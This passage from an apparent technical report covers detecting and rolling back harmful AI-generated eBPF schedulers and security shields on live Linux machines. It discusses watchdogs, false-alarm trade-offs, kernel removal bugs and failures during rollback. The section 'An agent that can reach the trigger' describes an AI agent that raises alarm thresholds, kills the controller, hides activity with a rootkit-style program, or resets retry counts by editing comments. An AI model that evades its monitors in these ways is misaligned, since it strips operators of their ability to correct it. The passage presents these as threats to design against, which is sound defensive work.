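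For schedulers, Hillion and Hodges recommend reusing a service's existing health checks, since a poor schedule often appears first as slow or failed requests. They also suggest watching queue delays both across the fleet and for individual processes. A fleet-wide 95th percentile can look normal while one tenant on one machine waits for seconds. They warn against deploying a new kernel and a new scheduler together, because if response times get worse, the operator can't easily tell which change to roll back.

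It is hard to run long tests when an agent writes a new scheduler every time the workload changes. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) avoids generating code at that point. It loads a small library of scheduling policies that the kernel has verified in advance, and the agent selects one by number. A switch typically takes 920 nanoseconds, and invalid numbers had no effect in 60,217 calls. On a server running a language model, switching between two policies completed 97% as much batch work as the policy designed for throughput and responded to bursts of requests as quickly as the one designed for low latency.

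Policies verified in advance still need testing, and a fixed library of them makes thorough testing practical. An operator could spend two weeks testing each of five policies, and the agent could then switch between them during a busy day. The switches need tests too. If one policy leaves tasks in a queue that the next policy never serves, those tasks will starve, even though each policy works well alone. Five policies have 5 × 4 = 20 possible switches, which an operator can test one by one. An agent that writes a new scheduler every hour creates an untested switch each time.

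## Stopping and undoing a change on a live system

Some harmful programs will pass every test, so operators also need a quick way to remove them from a running machine. The kernel does part of this itself for schedulers, but for shields and other eBPF programs, someone has to notice the harm, remove the program and decide what should replace it.

### How sched_ext removes a scheduler

Four kinds of event can start a removal:

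- **An error.** Either sched_ext or the scheduler's own code can report one.
- **A stalled task.** A watchdog, a timer that removes a component when expected progress doesn't happen, tracks how long each runnable task has waited. In the kernel's source code, Heo (2025) sets the limit at 30 seconds. A scheduler's author can choose a shorter limit but not a longer one.
- **A request.** An administrator can stop the scheduler's loader or press SysRq-S, an emergency key combination that the kernel handles directly.
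- **A stuck processor.** Code that Torvalds merged connects sched_ext to the kernel's general lock-up detectors.

The removal then takes three steps:

1. The kernel records the reason and stops reacting to further errors from that scheduler, so only one removal runs.
2. A helper thread switches the scheduler to bypass mode. Tasks then skip the eBPF code, and the kernel runs them in order of arrival, as a Linux kernel commit message explains.
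3. The kernel returns every task to EEVDF and unloads the scheduler.

Bypass mode is necessary because removing a faulty scheduler takes processor time, which that scheduler might never provide. According to the Linux kernel documentation, in this mode each task runs for up to 5 milliseconds at a time, and the kernel rebalances tasks across the processors every half second. After an error, the kernel gives the loader a record of what the scheduler was doing.

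A nested scheduler has a different fallback. While it is in bypass mode, the nearest working scheduler above it runs its tasks, according to another Linux kernel commit message. If a language model also generated that scheduler, the tenant's tasks may still run under a bad policy.

### What the watchdog misses

Suppose a scheduler makes a task wait 29 seconds, lets it run for 10 milliseconds, and then makes it wait again. No wait reaches 30 seconds, so the watchdog never acts. The task's share of a processor core is

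10 / (29,000 + 10) ≈ 0.03%.

The batch job from the earlier example needs an hour of processor time and would finish in two hours under EEVDF. Here it would need 360,000 turns, which would take about 121 days.

Even with a shorter limit, a task may get little CPU time. If the limit is W and the task runs for r at each turn, its share of CPU time can fall to about r / (W + r). With a limit of one second and turns of 10 milliseconds, that is 1%. Guaranteeing 20% would require a limit of 40 milliseconds, but tasks on a busy, healthy machine often wait longer than that. The limit is also set in the scheduler's code, so a model that writes the whole scheduler determines how strictly the kernel supervises it. Operators should set the limit themselves, for instance in the fixed part of a template.

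A stall that the scheduler didn't cause can also trigger the watchdog. Righi (2026), in *[PATCHSET v12 sched_ext/for-6.20] Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks*, shows a case in which a kernel worker thread didn't run for 5.043 seconds because a desktop program was running as a real-time task. Real-time tasks take precedence over everything that sched_ext manages, so no change to the scheduler could have prevented the stall.

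Linux now reserves 50 milliseconds of every second on each processor for sched_ext tasks by default, according to Righi (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] sched_ext*. This protects them from real-time tasks, but the scheduler controls which of its own tasks use that time, so the batch job could still get only 0.03%.

### Triggers for each tenant

To catch this kind of harm, an operator has to measure what each tenant gets. Zhang and colleagues' rule for accepting a scheduler can also tell the operator when to remove one, if the operator applies it to every tenant. If the batch job gets 50% of a core under EEVDF and must keep 85% of that, its minimum is 42.5%. A scheduler that gives it 5% or 0.03% fails at the first measurement.

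In production, the baseline changes with the workload. A tenant may complete little work because it has little to do, so the operator can count only the periods when the tenant has tasks waiting to run. A surge of customers slows every request under any scheduler, so the operator can leave a few machines with similar work on EEVDF for comparison. If response times double on those machines too, the new scheduler probably isn't the cause.

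#### False alarms and delay

A trigger that reacts to every bad measurement will remove good schedulers, and one that waits for more evidence will leave bad ones running. Suppose a controller (the software that decides when to remove a program) measures 20 tenants every 10 seconds, or 172,800 measurements a day. Suppose too that ordinary variation pushes a tenant past its limit in 1% of them. The controller can require several bad measurements in a row:

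| Bad measurements required | Delay before removal | False alarms on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | About 1,700 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | About 17 a day |
| 3 | 30 seconds | About one every 6 days |
| 4 | 40 seconds | About one every 19 months |

A threshold of three bad measurements in a row would cause about 170 false alarms a day across 1,000 machines, although it looks reasonable for one. The real figures would also be worse than those in the table, because bad measurements tend to come in groups. For example, a backup that slows a tenant for five minutes produces 30 in a row.

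The operator can ease this trade-off by setting two limits. If a tenant's share falls below a tenth of its baseline, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, so the controller can act after one or two measurements. If the share falls by only 20%, the controller can wait several minutes, because the delay does less harm to the tenant.

### Stopping other eBPF programs

sched_ext can recover automatically because the kernel has another scheduler ready and a simple sign of failure, a task that doesn't run. Other eBPF programs have no equivalent general fallback. If a filter drops every packet, the kernel can't tell whether the filter is faulty or the operator wants to cut off the network. It keeps running the filter until someone detaches it.

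Raj, in *[RFC bpf-next 0/4] bpf*, points out that detaching a program doesn't stop copies of it that are already running. Detaching is usually still enough, because a program such as a filter that takes 2 microseconds per packet will finish its last run almost at once. But if a program ran for 800 seconds, like the one that Jia, Sahu and colleagues tested, an administrator could detach it in the first second and still have to wait more than 13 minutes for it to finish.

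#### Why the kernel can't simply kill a program

If the kernel stopped a program between taking a lock and releasing it, every other processor that needed the lock would wait forever. If the kernel stopped a program that held a reference to a network socket, it could never free the socket. The verifier has proved that the program releases everything by the time it ends, but that proof doesn't cover a program stopped partway through.

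Deng's experimental patches record which resources a program holds while it runs, as *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) explains. The verifier works out the largest number of resources the program can hold at once, and the kernel reserves a table of that size. The kernel adds an entry when the program acquires a resource and removes the entry when the program releases it. To kill the program, the kernel could go through the table and call the right release function for each entry.

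Linux 6.13 had 39 pairs of kfuncs for acquiring and releasing resources, all marked as such in the source. The older helpers are not marked, so developers would have to list them by hand. The patches also slow every acquisition and release slightly, and they did not include the timer or the code to kill a program.

When the kernel stops a program, releasing its lock may not be enough to leave the data consistent. A reader of Alden's article objected that a program often takes a lock to make several changes that belong together. Suppose a program is moving 10 units from one counter to another, and the kernel stops it after the subtraction. Releasing the lock lets other programs continue, but they will read a total that is 10 too low. Another reader asked whether eBPF programs can leave the kernel's own data half-changed like this. They can at least do so with data in their maps.

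#### Running quickly to the end

Under Raj's proposal from April 2025, the kernel would replace the program's long-running calls with versions that return immediately, and the program would then follow its normal path to the end instead of stopping partway. Suppose a program acquires a reference to a task, repeats a function a million times and releases the reference. After the replacement, the loop would end early and the program would release the reference itself, so the kernel wouldn't need a table.

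A reviewer's reply, *Re*, identified several gaps. One eBPF program can call another, so someone could chain 32 programs that each run until their own time limit. A different program could also be attached to a function that the first one still calls as it exits, and could stall it. If a replaced function normally changes something that later code depends on, the rest of the program may behave wrongly. Nested schedulers would be especially difficult, because the top scheduler calls the ones below it.

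Sahu and Chintamaneni sent another version in September 2025. It uses the kernel's detector for stuck processors to start termination automatically. It handles long loops made with one particular helper, needs at least one free processor, and doesn't terminate nested programs together.

In 2026, eBPF programs still had to run to completion in the context in which they began, according to *Suspending and resuming BPF programs*, a summary of a talk at that year's developer summit. Operators therefore have to keep slow programs off the system. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF* proposes a tool that estimates a program's range of running times before installation. A simpler rule for generated shields would be to ban long loops, since checking a port number or an argument rarely requires them.

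### What removal leaves behind

Removing a program stops it from doing more harm but doesn't reverse what it has already done:

| Effect | What remains after removal | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped packets | Lost data, unless the sender tries again | Repeat the failed requests |
| Missed deadlines | A late report or an expired order | Repair each case by hand |
| Leaked data | Copies wherever the program sent them | Replace passwords and keys |
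| Altered maps | Wrong values that other programs still read | Restore a saved copy |
| Pinned links | Programs that are still attached | Delete the pins and check again |
| Actions outside the machine | Messages, payments or moved traffic | Reverse each one, if possible |

An operator who removes a program can easily overlook the changes it made to shared maps. Suppose a faulty shield adds customers' addresses to a blocklist map that a firewall also uses. After the operator removes the shield, the firewall keeps blocking those customers. The operator could restore a copy of the map saved before the shield was loaded, but that would also erase any legitimate additions made since. A log of the shield's changes would let the operator reverse only those.

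Killing the loader doesn't remove a program whose link is pinned. The operator has to delete the pin, close any other references, and then list the programs at the hook to confirm that the faulty one is gone.

Some leaked information remains usable after a thorough clean-up. For example, the kernel addresses that filetop leaked stay valid until the machine reboots, even if the operator removes the tool before then.

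Detaching a shield may not stop its effects from spreading outside the machine. If the shield makes a server look unhealthy, a load balancer may send the server's customers to another data centre, and detaching the shield a minute later doesn't bring them back. The other data centre may then become overloaded.

### A different fallback for each kind of program

Returning to EEVDF is almost always safe. If the alarm was false, the operator loses only the speed the generated scheduler had gained. This justifies using a sensitive trigger and removing the generated scheduler automatically.

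A shield covers a hole, and removing it reopens the hole. If the shield for UDP port 9000 starts refusing legitimate customers, the operator has several choices:

- load an earlier version that worked
- restrict the port to known customers
- stop the vulnerable service
- keep the shield and accept the refusals for a while

The best choice depends on how valuable the service is and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The operator should decide before loading the shield, when there is time to think. If the operator has to remove the shield because it is slowing the whole machine, they should stop the vulnerable service first.

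Attackers could also trigger automatic removal on purpose. If the controller detaches the shield whenever the shield refuses more than 1,000 requests a minute, an attacker can send 1,001 bad requests in a minute, wait for the shield to be removed, and then exploit the flaw. An alarm on a shield should therefore alert a person or switch to another protection, and never leave the service exposed. A tenant could similarly slow down its own service to get a scheduler removed, but this would do much less damage.

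A network program cannot safely be removed without a replacement. In the 2022 incident at Datadog, deleting Cilium's programs caused the outage. To undo a change, the operator should have the old version ready at the hook before detaching the new one.

### How the rollback itself can fail

#### Bugs in the removal code

The code that removes a scheduler is complicated, because it has to take control of tasks while other processors are still using the scheduler. Developers have found several ways for it to go wrong:

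- **Removal never starts.** Heo, in *[PATCH sched_ext/for-7.0-fixes] sched_ext*, describes a gap between the kernel recording an exit and waking the helper thread. If another task interrupted the removal at that point, the faulty scheduler might never let it continue. The kernel had already stopped reacting to errors, so the watchdog couldn't help.
- **Removal never finishes.** Heo, in *[PATCH v2 sched_ext/for-7.1-fixes] sched_ext*, fixes a deadlock between removing a scheduler and creating new processes. It arose only with support for nested schedulers.
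- **Removal crashes the machine.** A fault that *[PATCH v2] sched_ext* corrects let the kernel free a scheduler's code too early. The kernel then called a function in the freed code and panicked.
- **The alarm is false.** Heo (2026), in *Re*, traces one crash to a task that still pointed to a nested scheduler after the kernel had freed it. The watchdog read a meaningless time limit from the reused memory and declared a stall.
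- **Bypass mode is too slow.** After reports of poor progress, Heo (2025), in *[PATCH v3 02/14] sched_ext*, cut each task's turn in this mode from 20 milliseconds to 5.

Another race condition was still unfixed on August 15, 2026, when the testing service syzbot examined a patch for it. One processor could delete a scheduler's queue while another was still due to requeue its tasks. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* says this could cause a kernel panic. Falling back to EEVDF would not help then, because a panic stops the whole machine.

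Similar mistakes occur elsewhere in the kernel. Chen and colleagues describe code that, while undoing a partly completed operation, restored a reference to an object the kernel was about to free.

A long list of fixes doesn't show that removal often fails. Many of these faults occur only when two events happen at nearly the same moment, and several affect only nested schedulers, which are new. *[GIT PULL] sched_ext* (2026) also says that AI reviews are speeding up the discovery of bugs, so part of the increase comes from closer review. Nobody appears to have published how often removal fails in production, so operators have to plan for failure.

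#### A controller that can't run

If the controller is an ordinary task, the scheduler it has to remove also controls when the controller runs. Suppose the controller needs 50 milliseconds of processor time to read its measurements and order the removal, but gets 10 milliseconds every 29 seconds. It will need five turns, which will take almost two and a half minutes.

The controller can avoid depending on the sched_ext scheduler for processor time by running as a real-time or deadline task, which sched_ext never handles, according to the explainer *How sched_ext Works*. Everything the controller depends on needs the same protection. If it waits for an ordinary logging service, or gets current response times from an ordinary process, the scheduler can still delay it. The loader needs protection too, because even a killed process needs a little processor time to exit.

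Real-time priority doesn't fully guarantee that a task will run. *Merge tag 'sched_urgent_for_v6.17_rc4'* includes a fix for a bug that starved a real-time task because the kernel kept trying to queue one of the reserves that protect lower-priority tasks.

#### Loading the same fault again

Removing a scheduler achieves little if something reloads it straight away. Service managers often restart a program that has exited, and an agent may try again because its task is unfinished. Suppose the scheduler starves a tenant for 30 seconds before the watchdog removes it, and the loader starts it again five seconds later each time. The tenant is then starved for 30 of every 35 seconds, or 86% of the time.

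The loader should check why the scheduler stopped. The kernel's exit record distinguishes a stall or an error from harmless events, such as a change in the number of available processors, after which the record can include a restart request. The kernel also counts every scheduler load since boot, so a controller can detect repeated restarts that the loader doesn't report.

A retry limit has to apply to the job, not to one exact program. If it counts attempts separately for each program hash, an agent can reset the count by changing a comment or a constant.

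#### An agent that can reach the trigger

An agent can disable the controller without attacking it. It might raise a threshold because the alarm keeps interrupting its work, or try to fix a monitoring script that seems to give wrong results.

With root, an agent could also kill the controller or load an eBPF program that hides activity from it, as the rootkit ebpfkit did. The thresholds, the monitoring code and the power to stop the controller therefore need the same protection as the signing key. Some measurements should come from another machine, which can send ordinary requests to each tenant's service and time the answers. A program on the monitored machine can delay those answers, but it can't easily make a slow service appear fast, because the other machine does the timing.

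### Setting up removal before loading

No single safeguard covers all these failures, but an operator can arrange several so that each works when another has failed. For a generated scheduler, the arrangement could look like this:

1. **Prepare the return.** Save the relevant maps and store a known-good version on the local disk, since the network may not work when it is needed. For most schedulers, the known-good version is EEVDF. SchedCP's circuit breaker goes back to the last scheduler that worked, and LumOS restores the old settings.
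2. **Separate the controller.** Run it under an account that the agent can't use. Reserve processor time for it, for example 5 milliseconds in every 100, and let a second machine raise the alarm if its reports stop.
3. **Set an expiry time.** Load the scheduler for an hour, say, and have the loader exit unless the controller renews the permission every 20 seconds. If the controller crashes, the loader exits and the kernel returns to EEVDF. This works only if nobody has pinned the scheduler.
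4. **Escalate.** When a trigger fires, the controller first asks the loader to exit. If the scheduler is still active after two seconds, the controller sends the SysRq-S command, which it can do by writing to a special file. If that also fails, a hardware timer or the second machine resets the server.
5. **Limit retries.** After two failed attempts in a day, refuse further schedulers for that job until a person has looked at the record.

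A reset can bring the fault back if the machine loads the scheduler at startup. To prevent this, the controller can write a note to disk before each trial and delete it if the trial succeeds. If the note is still there when the machine boots, the trial did not succeed, so the startup software skips the scheduler.

A shield needs different settings. It should be pinned so that the service stays protected if the loader crashes, and its expiry should alert a person instead of removing it. Operators usually remove a shield once the machine has received the real patch. Shirudo accepts old signatures, so an operator can restore an earlier version of a shield without signing it again, although an intruder can exploit this to reload a faulty one.

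The operator also has to rehearse the removal on a machine that runs the same kernel version as production and is as busy as production gets. A good rehearsal loads a scheduler known to starve one test tenant and measures the time until that tenant's response times return to normal. It should include a run with the controller killed and another with the network disconnected. For a shield, the rehearsal should also check that the fallback blocks the attack. Even after 100 successful removals in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, so the operator still needs to be able to reset the machine from outside.
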